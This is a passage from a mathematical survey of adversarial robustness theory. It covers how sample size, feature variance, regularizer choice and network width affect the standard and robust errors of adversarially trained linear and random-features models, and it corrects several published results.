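The training budget ε_train cannot be chosen as freely under ℓ∞ attacks. With unlimited data, training thresholds the coordinates of μ at ε_train, but the lowest robust error requires thresholding them at ε_test. A mismatch between the two budgets therefore increases robust error in a way that more samples cannot fix.

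For the linear rule without label noise, Taheri and colleagues found that adversarial training barely changed the robust error at a fixed sample ratio. More data considerably lowered both the standard and robust errors.

Neither group found double descent in these experiments. Taheri and colleagues report that both errors fell steadily as δ grew, with a second sharp drop just above the separability threshold. In least squares, the risk peaks at d = n because the norm of the fitted parameter vector becomes extremely large. A classifier's norm also becomes extremely large as the sample ratio approaches the separability threshold from above, but this norm does not affect its errors. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi note that double descent occurs in classification without an adversary if the model uses only some of the relevant features.

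### Can more data hurt?

Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, argued instead that more training data can make an adversarially trained classifier worse on clean inputs. They analyzed a mixture model with the linear loss −y x·θ and an ℓ∞ attack. Each weight must lie between −W and W, because the loss would otherwise have no minimum. The features are independent with nonnegative means, and the number of dimensions stays fixed as n grows.

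Their theorem describes three cases:

- Against a weak adversary, whose budget is well below every feature mean, each additional sample lowers the expected loss on clean test data.
- Against a medium adversary, whose budget is close to the feature means but below them, the loss falls, rises and falls again as n grows. The proof assumes that all features have the same ratio of mean to standard deviation. If the features are identical, the rising stretch becomes arbitrarily long as the budget approaches the mean.
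- Against a strong adversary, whose budget is at least as large as every feature mean, the loss eventually rises with every additional sample.

The theorem relies on a closed form for the trained weights, in which feature j has weight W sign(uⱼ − ε sign(uⱼ)), where uⱼ is the average of yᵢxᵢⱼ over the training set. If |uⱼ| is smaller than ε, this weight has the opposite sign to uⱼ.

The published formula cannot solve the stated training problem. Suppose uⱼ = 0.5, ε = 1 and W = 1. A weight of −1 adds 0.5 to the clean training loss and the attack adds another 1, for a total of 1.5, while a weight of zero adds nothing. The minimizer sets the weight to zero whenever |uⱼ| is below ε. The formula is instead the best response to an adversary who always shifts the data by the full ε against the sign of uⱼ, even if the classifier has reversed its weight.

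The correction changes the result for medium adversaries. The table shows the average trained weight with W = 1 for a single feature with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, the values Min and colleagues use in their plots. The expected clean loss is the negative of this weight, so a larger weight is better.

| n | ε = 0.9, published formula | ε = 0.9, actual minimizer | ε = 1.2, published formula | ε = 1.2, actual minimizer |
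| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.56 | −0.13 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.69 | −0.68 | 0.16 |

With the actual minimizer, more data always helps when the attack budget ε is below the mean, so double descent disappears. When ε exceeds the mean, more data still eventually reduces accuracy on clean data. With few samples, noise sometimes lifts the estimated mean above ε, and the classifier uses the feature. As the sample grows, the estimate settles below ε and the classifier drops the feature. This is the right response because the feature is useless against this adversary, but the feature would have helped on clean data.

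The linear loss makes this effect unusually stark. It never levels off, so each weight jumps between zero and its limit, and the features do not interact. The clean loss also measures the average margin, not the share of correct labels.

Min and colleagues also tested other losses. In one experiment, the classifier's only parameter was a threshold on a single feature with mean and standard deviation 1, and the loss counted misclassified points. The test error rose with n for budgets above 1, and rose and then fell for budgets between 0.7 and 1. The second result is some evidence, independent of the faulty formula, for a medium regime.

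They also constructed a case in which more data always hurts under the 0–1 loss. Points lie in N columns in the plane, with one positive point at height m and one negative point at height −m in each column. The classifier is a step function whose height can differ between columns and stays at zero in columns without training data. To protect a positive training point from a perturbation of size ε, the step has to be lower than m − ε. If ε exceeds 2m, the step is then below the negative point in the same column, so the classifier gets that point wrong. Training on more columns therefore creates more errors. The construction requires a classifier that can treat each column separately, which a linear classifier cannot do.

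The evidence for the hinge loss is harder to interpret. In two dimensions with mean (1, 1), Min and colleagues found that the clean test loss of a support vector machine fell with n at small budgets and rose with n at large ones. The change occurred between budgets of 0.5 and 0.7, even though the direction of the mean is optimal in this symmetric problem for every budget below 1. The hinge loss also depends on the length of θ, which adversarial training shortens, so the loss can rise even if the share of misclassified points does not.

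In the proportional limit, more data can raise the standard error, though only slightly and under strong ℓ∞ budgets. In the ℓ∞ table, the standard error at a budget of 2/√d is 32.0% at δ = 2 and 33.0% at δ = 10, and it approaches 33.6% with unlimited data. The same mechanism remains in the corrected linear model. Sampling noise lifts some coordinates with useful information about the class above the threshold. More data removes the noise, so training sets these coordinates to zero.

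Logistic training should behave in nearly the same way as hinge-loss training, because the loss affects the direction only through ρ, which is close to 1 at such a large budget. The steady improvement reported by Taheri et al. and by Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi applies to the budgets they plotted. At a test budget of 2/√d, even the best linear classifier has a robust error of 45.7%, so there would be little reason to train against an attack that strong.

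## Data covariance and the choice of features to defend

Most of the exact classification results so far assume that all features have the same variance, so no feature is easier for an ℓ2 adversary to exploit than another. When variances differ, some features are much easier to exploit, and training can protect them more strongly. Tanner and colleagues analyze which features to protect when labels follow a linear rule.

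### The Block Feature Model

Their Block Feature Model divides the features into blocks. All features in a block share four properties:

- the variance v of the feature across inputs
- the importance t, which is the average squared coefficient in the true parameter θ₀
- the exposure a, which sets how far the adversary can move the feature at test time
- the protection p, which sets how far the adversary can move it during training

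A perturbation z is allowed at test time if the sum of zᵢ²/aᵢ is at most ε_test². The worst allowed perturbation shifts the prediction by ε_test √(Σ aᵢθᵢ²). The training attack has the same form, with ε_train and the protections pᵢ in place of ε_test and the exposures aᵢ. If every aᵢ and pᵢ equals 1, both attacks are ordinary ℓ2 attacks.

A block's usefulness is the average of the label y times the block's contribution to the true score x·θ₀, which measures how well that contribution agrees with the label. Its robustness is the same average after the worst perturbation of the block.

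Suppose the features form two blocks of equal size, with variances 1 and 1/16. The coefficients in the second block are four times as large, so each block supplies half the variance of x·θ₀, which we scale to 1. Without label noise, both blocks have a usefulness of 0.40. Under a uniform attack with a budget of 0.2, the first block has a robustness of 0.26 and the second −0.17. The second block is useful but not robust because the large coefficients that make up for its small variance also amplify the attack.

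### One type of feature

As in the exact formulas, let c be the alignment between a classifier's prediction and the score that determines the label, and let k be the largest shift in the prediction an attack can cause, measured in its standard deviations. The standard error depends only on c, while the boundary error rises with both c and k.

Tanner and colleagues describe the two errors as competing goals, because better alignment lowers the standard error and raises the boundary error. But if k is fixed, better alignment always lowers their sum, because every point within k of the boundary is lost whatever the alignment, and better alignment leaves fewer errors beyond that distance. With a single block of variance 1, a uniform attack and noiseless labels, k equals the budget. At a budget of 0.5, the errors in percent are:

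| Alignment c | Standard error | Boundary error | Robust error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50.0 | 19.1 | 69.1 |
| 0.8 | 20.5 | 24.0 | 44.4 |
| 0.95 | 10.1 | 28.8 | 38.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 38.3 | 38.3 |

The boundary error rises because a more accurate classifier has more correct answers to lose.

Tanner and colleagues show in Proposition 4.1 that, with one block, adversarial training changes the standard and robust errors by at most a constant divided by δ, so its effect vanishes as data accumulate. This happens because the trained classifier is a shrunken copy of θ₀ plus sampling noise. The shrinkage does not affect the errors, and the noise disappears as δ grows, so every training budget leads to the same direction.

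The 1/δ rate relies on label noise. Without label noise, the limit is the same, but the standard error is proportional to the angle between the classifier and θ₀, and this angle shrinks only like 1/√δ after adversarial training.

The proposition's conclusion does not carry over to the setting of Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, although Tanner and colleagues write that the proposition covers it. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani do assume a single type of feature, but they study regression, where the trade-off over the length of θ remains even with unlimited data.

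### Two types of feature

When blocks differ in variance, k depends on how the classifier divides its weight between them, and adversarial training can have a lasting effect. With unlimited data and no ridge penalty, the self-consistent equations imply that training multiplies each coefficient of θ₀ by

v/(v + κp),

up to a factor common to all features. The number κ is zero without an adversary and becomes very large as the training budget approaches the value at which training returns the zero vector. If protection is uniform, low-variance features shrink most, as in ridge regression.

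In the two-block example, only the weight of the second block relative to the first matters. A relative weight of 1 is the true rule. The table gives the errors in percent for a test budget of 0.2.

| Relative weight of the low-variance block | Standard error | Boundary error | Robust error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 44.0 | 44.0 |
| 0.5 | 10.2 | 22.1 | 32.4 |
| 0.25 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 29.9 |
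| 0 | 25.0 | 8.6 | 33.6 |

Reducing the weight of the low-variance block makes the classifier less accurate but harder to attack. The first reductions do little harm to robustness, because the newly misclassified points lie near the decision boundary, where an adversary could already have changed their predicted labels. Later reductions cause errors farther from the boundary, and these eventually outweigh the benefit of being harder to attack.

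Proposition 4.2 concerns such a pair of blocks under a uniform attack with unlimited data. It assumes that the low-variance block already has at least as much protection relative to its variance as the other block. Tanner and colleagues conclude that protecting the low-variance block more strongly lowers the boundary error and raises the standard error. Their expansion implies that a small change of this kind lowers the robust error if

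2φ(k) Φ(ck/√(1 − c²)) × (decrease in k) > e^(−k²/(2(1 − c²))) / (π√(1 − c²)) × (decrease in c),

where φ and Φ are the standard Gaussian density and distribution function. The left side is the share of points that the adversary can no longer flip. The right side is the share of newly misclassified points that were previously out of the adversary's reach.

According to the published proposition, the condition is different and always holds for small enough test budgets. This cannot be true when the low-variance block gets extra protection, because the robust error approaches the standard error as the test budget goes to zero, and this protection raises the standard error. The published condition fits the opposite change, moving protection to the high-variance block, which improves the alignment. The condition also leaves out how quickly c and k change. In the example, halving the weight of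 the low-variance block lowers the robust error from 44.0% to 32.4% at a budget of 0.2, but raises it from 11.6% to 14.7% at a budget of 0.05.

### Why uniform protection works well

Tanner and colleagues compared three defences in a model with block variances of 5 and 0.2. The first protected the high-variance block twice as strongly as the low-variance block, the second protected both equally, and the third protected the low-variance block twice as strongly. In both theory and simulations in 1,000 dimensions, stronger protection of the low-variance block raised the standard error and lowered the boundary error when data were plentiful. It did not always improve the robust error.

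They recommend uniform protection because it already affects the less robust features most, as the shrinkage formula shows. Even the first of their three defences shrinks the low-variance block more, because the variances differ by a factor of 25 and the protections by only a factor of 2. Protection proportional to variance shrinks all coefficients by the same factor, so it does not change the classifier's direction.

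For a uniform attack and unlimited data, the classifier with the best alignment for a given k usually has the coefficients of θ₀ multiplied by v/(v + κ), and uniform protection produces exactly this pattern. In the two-block example, κ = 0.25 multiplies the two blocks by 0.8 and 0.2, which gives the relative weight of 0.25 in the table. The low-variance block then needs no special treatment, provided that one tunes the training budget. If the test budget is very large, however, the best classifier gives this block less weight than uniform protection can. For a non-uniform attack, by the same reasoning, the protection of each feature should equal its exposure.

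The comparison of the three defences does not test this argument, because Tanner and colleagues held the training budget fixed. A defence may look better at one budget only because it shrank the low-variance block by a more suitable amount. They also found that uniform protection was effective in small tests on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST.

Variances that follow a power law give features many levels of robustness instead of two. Tanner and colleagues set the variance of the i-th feature proportional to i^−β and gave all features equal importance, exposure and protection. At β = 1.5 and large sample ratios, adversarial training again lowered the boundary error and raised the standard error, but had no consistent effect on their sum. They note that a larger β leaves fewer robust features.

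A larger β can also reduce the accuracy lost by ignoring the other features. Suppose there are 1,000 features with β = 1.5 and coefficients of equal size, and the adversary's budget shifts the true rule's prediction by half a standard deviation. Without label noise, the true rule has zero standard error but a robust error of 38.3%. The first ten features account for 78% of the score's variance, and a classifier that uses only those ten has a standard error of 15.4% and a robust error of 17.8%. If all the variances were equal, dropping features would give no protection.

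### Which attack directions can be defended

An attack can also concentrate on particular directions. If it moves inputs only along a direction u orthogonal to θ₀, it cannot change x·θ₀, so the true rule has no boundary error. A trained classifier is vulnerable to this attack only because it has some weight along u from sampling noise. Protecting u during training removes this weight without removing anything useful for classification.

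Tanner and colleagues tested this at a sample ratio of 100, with an attack concentrated on features that were orthogonal to θ₀ on average. With a large enough training budget, the boundary error fell to zero, so the robust error equalled the standard error.

An attack along θ₀ is different because the classifier must use that direction to predict the label. Suppose the inputs are isotropic, the labels are noiseless, and the adversary can move an input by up to 0.5, only along θ₀. The true rule then has a robust error of 38.3%. Turning the classifier until its alignment with θ₀ is 0.95 lowers the robust error only to 37.2% and raises the standard error from zero to 10.1%.

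This turn is a side effect of adversarial training. Protecting θ₀ shrinks the fitted parameter's component along θ₀ but not the sampling noise in other directions, so the alignment falls. In the corresponding experiment, the robust error was lowest at one particular training budget, so the budget had to be tuned. For an attack direction that combines θ₀ and u, training can remove the vulnerability along u but not along θ₀.

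This argument about directions is partly heuristic, because the exact theorem does not cover attacks and defences that depend on θ₀.

The conflict along θ₀ also depends on which perturbations are allowed. Robust error includes perturbations that push an input across the true boundary, so Tanner and colleagues also define a class-preserving error, which allows only perturbations that leave the true rule's label unchanged. If a classifier matches the true rule, no such perturbation can change its prediction, so its class-preserving error equals its standard error. Under this measure, the true rule would be the best classifier in the two-block example at every budget. The measure is useful for theory but hard to apply to real data, because it requires knowing the true rule.

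### Data near a low-dimensional subspace

The many pixels of an image do not vary independently. Javanmard and Mehrabi (2021), in *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, study whether such structure weakens the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. In the simplest version of their model, r latent features z follow a Gaussian mixture with identity covariance. A matrix W maps them to an input x = Wz with d > r dimensions, so all inputs lie in an r-dimensional subspace.

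Let σ be the smallest factor by which W stretches a latent vector. For a linear classifier θ in this subspace, the prediction's standard deviation within a class is at least σ‖θ‖₂, while an ℓ2 attack shifts the prediction by at most ε‖θ‖₂. The shift is therefore at most ε/σ standard deviations, and the boundary error is at most ε/(σ√(2π)). If ε/σ goes to zero as d grows, the boundary error of the most accurate classifier vanishes. In the limit, its robust error equals the lowest possible standard error, so it minimizes both errors.

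For example, suppose that every input coordinate has variance 1 within each class and that W stretches all latent directions equally. Then σ = √(d/r). Javanmard and Mehrabi cite an estimate that MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, have an intrinsic dimension of about 14. With d = 784, r = 14 and a budget of 1, the attack shifts the prediction by at most 0.13 standard deviations, and the boundary error is at most about 5%. With 784 latent dimensions, the shift could be a full standard deviation. The typical length of an input is about the same in both cases, but with 14 latent dimensions the variation is concentrated in fewer directions, so each has a larger variance.

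The result is weaker for ℓ∞ attacks. If an adversary can change every coordinate by ε, the length of the perturbation can grow like √d, which cancels the benefit of a larger d. In the equal-stretch example, the condition becomes ε√r → 0, which no fixed ε > 0 satisfies, however large d/r is.

Low-dimensional data do not protect every classifier. Javanmard and Mehrabi show that a classifier using only the first input coordinate keeps a positive boundary error however large d/r becomes. Such a classifier does not combine evidence from many coordinates, so the adversary needs to change only one.

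Adversarial training avoids this problem and does not require W. A component of θ orthogonal to the subspace would not change any prediction on clean data, but it would make θ longer and so increase the adversarial loss. The fitted parameter therefore has no such component, and its boundary error vanishes under the same condition. Gradient descent without an adversary also stays in the subspace if it starts from zero, so this result does not show that an adversary is necessary. If data are limited, the adversarially trained classifier's standard error can remain above the minimum.

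In simulations with 100 dimensions and 300 samples, Javanmard and Mehrabi found that the boundary error of adversarially trained linear classifiers fell towards zero as d/r grew. The error also fell towards zero with three nonlinear maps from latent features to inputs, which their theorem for trained classifiers does not cover.

They then fitted low-dimensional Gaussian mixtures to MNIST images of zeros and sixes and generated new images from these mixtures, for which they could compute the most accurate classifier. Its measured boundary error under attacks of ℓ2 norm 12 fell to zero as the latent dimension decreased. However, they computed the attacks on a separate neural network, not the classifier itself. A perturbation of norm 12 has a larger norm than a typical MNIST image, so an adversary who targeted the classifier directly could erase most images. The measured errors therefore probably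 understate the worst case.

The theory also assumes that inputs do not vary outside the subspace. If they vary slightly in other directions and this variation helps predict the label, those directions act like the low-variance block in the earlier example. The most accurate classifier then uses them, and an attacker can exploit them with a small perturbation.

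## Choosing the regularizer to match the attack

Adversarial training is often combined with an explicit penalty on the weights, which requires choosing a norm to penalize. Vilucchio and colleagues compared penalties in the linear-rule model and found that the best one moves towards the dual of the attack norm as the attack budget grows. For an ℓ∞ attack, this means moving from an ℓ2 to an ℓ1 penalty. The gain from choosing the better penalty is largest when data are scarce, but the classifiers are then barely better than guessing.

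### The limiting errors

With independent standard Gaussian inputs, training minimizes

Σᵢ ℓ((yᵢ xᵢ·θ − ε‖θ‖∗)/√d) + λ Σⱼ |θⱼ|^r,

where r is the order of the penalty and λ its strength. The budget ε is the same in training and testing. For an ℓp attack, let p∗ be the order of the dual norm. The errors again depend on three averages over the coordinates: m, of θ₀ⱼθⱼ (agreement with the true parameter); q, of θⱼ² (length); and P, of |θⱼ|^p∗ (exposure to the attack). They enter only through two ratios,

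c = m/√((σ₀² + τ²)q) and k = ε₀P^(1/p∗)/√q,

where σ₀² is the variance of the coordinates of θ₀, τ² is the variance of the label noise, and ε₀ is the budget on a scale that does not change with d. (For ℓ∞ attacks, ε = ε₀/√d.) As before, c is the alignment, k is the largest shift in standard deviations of the prediction, and the standard error is arccos(c)/π. It therefore falls as the alignment rises, while the boundary error rises if k stays fixed. A remark in the 2024 paper has this the wrong way round, and the 2026 journal version repeats it. The formulas themselves are right, and Tanner and colleagues describe both directions correctly.

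A penalty can therefore help in two ways, by improving c or by reducing k. Under an ℓ∞ attack, k equals ε₀‖θ‖₁/(√d‖θ‖₂). It is ε₀ if all weights have the same magnitude, 0.80ε₀ if they resemble Gaussian draws, and close to zero if only a few weights are nonzero.

The self-consistent equations also show how an explicit penalty combines with the attack. Each trained weight minimizes

V̂θⱼ²/2 − hⱼθⱼ + λ|θⱼ|^r + P̂|θⱼ|^p∗,

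where hⱼ is a noisy copy of the true weight. The attack contributes the last term. If r = p∗, the last two terms merge into one with strength λ + P̂, so the dual penalty strengthens a penalty that adversarial training already applies.

### Why sparse weights help when data are scarce

A simpler classifier shows what an ℓ1 penalty does. Its weight vector is the average of yᵢxᵢ over the training set, with the coordinates soft-thresholded so that small ones become zero. The next table gives the standard error followed by the robust error, in percent, for Gaussian θ₀, noiseless labels and an ℓ∞ test budget of 0.3/√d.

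| Share of nonzero weights | δ = 0.1 | δ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 42.1 / 51.8 | 28.6 / 38.7 |
| 62% | 42.5 / 49.9 | 29.7 / 37.4 |
| 32% | 43.6 / 48.8 | 33.0 / 38.2 |
| 13% | 45.1 / 48.4 | 37.3 / 40.6 |
| 5% | 46.7 / 48.6 | 41.5 / 43.4 |

Thresholding multiplies the alignment by the same factor at both sample ratios. At δ = 0.1 the alignment is already low, so there is little accuracy to lose, and the best threshold drops most of the weights. At δ = 1 the best threshold drops only about a third of them.

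Always predicting the same label gives an error of 50% with or without an attack. At δ = 0.1, the classifier that keeps every weight has a higher error than this, and even the best threshold gets less than two percentage points below 50%. With an attack budget of 0.5/√d, keeping every weight gives a robust error of 58%, while the best threshold gives just under 50%. Most of this gain comes from making the classifier hard to attack rather than informative.

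### The measured advantage of the dual penalty

Vilucchio and colleagues computed the errors for logistic loss under ℓ∞ attacks, choosing the best λ for each penalty. They compared the robust error of ℓ2 and ℓ1 penalties for sample ratios from about 0.1 to 1 and values of ε₀ from about 0.1 to 0.5. The difference ranges from about 4 percentage points in favour of ℓ2 to about 10 in favour of ℓ1. The ℓ1 penalty gives lower robust error when the attack budget is large and data are scarce. Simulations in 1,000 dimensions agreed with the theory at ε₀ = 0.2.

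The advantage of the ℓ1 penalty comes from the boundary error, which vanishes as δ goes to zero with ℓ1 but not with ℓ2 or ℓ3. However, in the numerical solutions at ε₀ = 0.3 and a fixed λ of 0.001, the alignment shrinks roughly like δ^0.91 with ℓ1 and like δ^0.5 with ℓ2, so the standard error of the ℓ1 classifier approaches 50% faster. These exponents are fits to computed curves, not proven rates.

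In 2024, Vilucchio and colleagues claimed "significant" benefits for both robustness and accuracy, but they dropped that word in the 2026 version. The effect on accuracy depends on the true parameter θ₀, as in the Gaussian mixture. Thresholding lowers the alignment if θ₀ has Gaussian coordinates, but could raise it if θ₀ is sparse.

The best order r of the penalty changes gradually with the attack budget. At δ = 1, it moves from r = 2 for a very weak ℓ∞ attack to r = 1 for a strong one. The reason is easiest to see when the penalty is strong, because the weights are then small and the loss is nearly linear. If we also ignore the attack's own thresholding, each weight is proportional to |hⱼ|^(1/(r−1)), with the sign of hⱼ. An order of 1.5 squares the magnitudes of the estimates hⱼ, which makes the weights more uneven, while an order of 3 takes their square roots, which makes the weights more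 alike.

| Order r | Alignment relative to r = 2 | Shift k divided by ε₀ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 0.92 | 0.58 |

Without an attack, r = 2 is best because only the alignment matters. As the attack budget grows, the smaller shift at r = 1.5 comes to outweigh the lost alignment. Setting r = 3 gives worse alignment and a larger shift than r = 2. However, r = 3 is the dual choice for an ℓ3/2 attack, and under that attack the best r approached 3 as the budget grew.

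This comparison tunes λ but sets the training budget equal to the test budget, which disadvantages the ℓ2 penalty. With a very strong ℓ2 penalty, ℓ∞ adversarial training returns exactly the average of yᵢxᵢ, soft-thresholded at ε_train. A training budget of about 0.64/√d therefore produces the best classifier in the table at δ = 1, and about 4.9/√d does so at δ = 0.1. Tuning the training budget as well would probably remove some of ℓ1's advantage.

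The same principle applies to attacks that can move some features further than others. Let the attack norm be √(Δ·AΔ) for a matrix A, and let the penalty be θ·Bθ. The dual choice is B = A⁻¹, which penalizes a feature more heavily if the adversary can move it further. Vilucchio and colleagues tested this with two equal blocks of features whose entries in A were 1 and 2.5. The dual penalty had a lower robust error than either the ℓ2 penalty or B = A, and the gap grew with the attack budget. But the robust errors were roughly 45% to 60%, so here too some classifiers did worse than a constant prediction.

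The 2026 version adds a test on MNIST zeros and ones, in which the ℓ1 penalty did best against ℓ∞ attacks. This is weak evidence because the errors were only about 0.2% to 1.2% on 1,000 test images, or roughly 2 to 12 images. The test also used λ = 0.001 for every penalty, although the same λ does not give the same amount of regularization for different norms.

### What the Rademacher bounds add

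The exact formulas require Gaussian inputs, and their equations do not make it obvious which penalty will win. Vilucchio and colleagues therefore also derive upper bounds that hold for any data distribution. These use the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random labels. Give each training input a random sign σᵢ, find the model in the class whose scores agree best with the signs, and average the agreement over many draws:

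R = E[max over θ in the class of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ xᵢ·θ].

A class that fits random signs well can also fit noise in the real labels. For robust error, the worst perturbation first changes each score. With probability at least 1 − η, every classifier in the class then satisfies

robust error ≤ training error under attack + 2R + 3√(ln(2/η)/(2n)),

where the training error also counts points with an attacked margin below 1.

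The complexity R is at most the sum of a term for clean data and a term for the attack, which is

(ε/(2√n)) × (the largest ‖θ‖∗ in the class).

For an ℓ∞ adversary, the attack term grows like √d if the class consists of all θ with ‖θ‖₂ ≤ 1, but does not grow with d if the constraint is ‖θ‖₁ ≤ 1. This suggests a penalty that keeps the dual of the attack norm small, which in this case is the ℓ₁ norm.

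That comparison unfairly favors ℓ1 because the second class is much smaller. A dense Gaussian θ₀ of Euclidean length 1 has an ℓ1 norm of about 0.8√d, and an ℓ1 class large enough to contain it has an attack term only 20% lower than the ℓ2 class's. For matrix norms, Vilucchio and colleagues make the fairer comparison by taking the smallest class that contains a given θ₀. They show that the dual penalty minimizes the attack term for every θ₀.

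In both the bound and the exact formula, the dual norm controls the damage from an attack, but they differ on when this matters. For n = d = 10,000, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3/√d and the class ‖θ‖₂ ≤ 1, the clean term is about 1, so the bound on the robust error exceeds 100% and is uninformative. The attack term is only 0.0015, because the attack subtracts the same amount from every margin and the random signs almost cancel when they multiply a constant.

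For a dense θ₀, the clean term is also about three times larger with the ℓ1 class. Someone choosing by the bound would therefore pick ℓ2 at every budget in the exact calculations and miss the switch to ℓ1. The bound limits the gap between training and test error, whereas the ℓ1 penalty helps mainly by lowering the boundary error itself.

### Attacks that leave the true score unchanged

The class-preserving error of the previous section excludes perturbations that change the true label. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, study a stricter version, in which the adversary must leave the true score x·θ₀ unchanged. Such an adversary can change the prediction for x if and only if, apart from ties,

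ε × (the smallest value of ‖θ − νθ₀‖∗ over all numbers ν) > |x·θ|.

This attack can exploit only the part of the classifier that θ₀ cannot account for. They recommend a dual-norm penalty here too, because ‖θ‖∗ is an upper bound on the distance in the formula. But shrinking all the weights equally does not help, since it reduces both sides of the inequality by the same factor, so the penalty has to change the relative sizes of the weights.

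Under an ℓ2 attack with isotropic inputs and noiseless labels, the restriction has the same effect as multiplying the budget by √(1 − c²), where c is the classifier's alignment. Better alignment is the only protection in this setting. For a classifier with alignment 0.8 and a budget of 0.5, the restriction lowers the robust error from 44.4% to 34.1%.

### Why adversarial training is more than an ℓ2 penalty

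An ℓ2 attack penalizes the length of θ, so a well-chosen ℓ2 penalty might make it redundant. In regression, tuned ridge has standard risk no higher than adversarial training. In classification, with isotropic data and a uniform defence, Tanner and colleagues found that the standard error still depended on ε_train even when they chose the λ that minimized this error at each sample ratio.

The logistic loss shows why. Write θ as a length L times a unit vector u, and absorb the factor 1/√d into L. The fitted direction is a weighted sum of the yᵢxᵢ in which point i has weight

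1/(1 + exp(L(yᵢxᵢ·u − ε_train))).

This weight falls to one half at a distance ε_train, the training budget, on the correct side of the boundary. The length determines how abruptly the weight falls. An ℓ2 penalty can change the length, but without an adversary the weight is always one half at the boundary.

For small training budgets, Tanner and colleagues approximate adversarial training by ordinary training with two added terms,

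λ₁√(θ·Mθ) + λ₂ θ·Mθ,

where M is the defence matrix. A Taylor expansion of the loss shows where they come from. The attack reduces every margin by an amount proportional to ε_train√(θ·Mθ), so the first-order change in the loss contains the norm and the second-order change contains its square. With a uniform defence, the first term is proportional to the Euclidean length of θ. Unlike an ℓ1 penalty, it does not favour sparse weights.

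In their comparison, the approximation reproduced the shape of the learning curves but was less stable numerically. With a uniform defence and fixed coefficients, it cannot explain why ε_train still matters after tuning, because ridge-penalized training has exactly the same solution θ when the coefficient on the squared norm is λ₂ + λ₁/(2‖θ‖₂). In adversarial training, the coefficients change with θ because they depend on the slope and curvature of the loss at every training point, and fixing them removes the effect that a ridge penalty cannot reproduce.

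## Random features models: when more parameters harm robustness

A linear model has one weight per input dimension, so adding parameters also changes the data, and its formulas cannot isolate the effect of widening a network. Random features models, which are two-layer networks with a random, fixed first layer, can be widened while the data stay the same. In *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, Hassani and Javanmard (2022) derived the exact robust risk of these models after adversarial training and found that, beyond a certain width, adding features usually increased it.

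### Separating width from dimension

Besides n and d, a random features model has a third size, the number of features N. Its prediction is

f(x) = Σⱼ θⱼ a(wⱼ·x), with a(z) = max(z, 0) − 1/√(2π).

The N directions wⱼ are fixed random vectors of length 1, and training adjusts only the N weights θⱼ. The activation a is the ReLU function, shifted so that every feature has mean zero.

Hassani and Javanmard keep the regression data of the earlier sections, with θ₀ of length 1. The adversary moves the input x, not the features, by an ℓ2 distance of at most ε, and the training and test budgets are equal. N, n and d go to infinity while N/d and n/d, which they call ψ₁ and ψ₂, stay fixed, so ψ₂ is the sample ratio δ. They measure overparametrization by N/n. At n/d = 3, increasing N/n from 0.5 to 5 increases N/d from 1.5 to 15 without changing the data.

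### From ReLU features to a Gaussian problem

The prediction is linear in θ but not in x, so the closed form for the worst perturbation no longer applies. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi had suggested replacing the nonlinear features with Gaussian ones that have the same covariance. Hassani and Javanmard carried this out for regression in four steps.

The first step is to find the worst perturbation. ReLU is linear on each side of zero, and an attack of fixed length ε changes the input of a typical unit by only about ε/√d. Few units switch sides, so near x the network behaves like a linear function whose gradient is the sum of θⱼwⱼ over the active units. The largest error under attack is then approximately |y − f(x)| plus ε times the length of this gradient. The approximation error vanishes as d grows, provided no single weight dominates.

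The second step shows that this length is nearly the same at almost every input. Let b = ½Σⱼθⱼwⱼ, the average gradient. In the limit, the matrix formula of Hassani and Javanmard for the gradient length S simplifies to

S² = ‖b‖² + ‖θ‖²/4.

The second term appears because different inputs activate different halves of the units. S measures the network's sensitivity, since an attack of size ε shifts its prediction by εS.

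The next step uses Gaussian equivalence. Each feature a(wⱼ·x) is the sum of ½wⱼ·x and a remainder that is uncorrelated with wⱼ·x and has standard deviation 0.30. A weighted sum of many such remainders is close to Gaussian, so each remainder can be replaced by 0.30uⱼ, where the uⱼ are independent standard Gaussians drawn afresh for every input. Because the trained weights depend on the data, this step also requires a proof that training on the substitute features leads to the same limiting risk. Hassani and Javanmard prove this by adapting an argument from ordinary training.

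The last step applies the CGMT to the Gaussian problem, which leaves a min-max problem in five scalars. The robust risk has the same form as in linear regression,

robust risk = M² + 2√(2/π) M εS + ε²S²,

where M² = σ² + ‖b − θ₀‖² + 0.091‖θ‖² is the standard risk. The network acts as a linear model with parameter b plus noise from the nonlinear remainders. In simulations with 100 dimensions and 300 samples, gradient descent closely matched the predicted risks.

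### How robust risk changes with width

Without an adversary, the risk follows the double descent curve. It peaks at N = n and is lowest at infinite width. At n/d = 3, Hassani and Javanmard found that an adversary changes this in several ways:

- Without noise and for budgets up to 0.5, the robust risk is lowest at a finite N/n above 1 and rises beyond it. With a noise variance of 0.5, the same happens for budgets up to 0.05.
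- For budgets of 1 or more, the robust risk rises to a peak and then falls, but at every width it stays above 1 + σ², the risk of always predicting zero.
- The peak lies at N/n above 1 and moves right as the budget grows.

The second result is less surprising than it looks, because at these budgets even the best linear rule is at most slightly better than the zero model. With no noise and a budget of 1, the formula for linear models gives the best linear rule a robust risk of 0.90, compared with 1 for the zero model. The error from training on a limited sample easily outweighs that advantage, and above a budget of 1.25 no linear rule does better than the zero model.

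With plentiful data, the best network can be underparametrized. In one plot for a budget of 0.1, the robust risk rises with N/n over the whole range when n/d is 100 or 1,000. In another, the lowest risk is at N/n below 1 whenever n/d is at least 10. At n/d = 100, a network with N/n = 0.1 already has ten features per input dimension, enough to represent the linear rule with a squared error of about 0.04. More features improve the approximation only slightly and make it easier to fit noise.

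### Why wide networks memorize under attack

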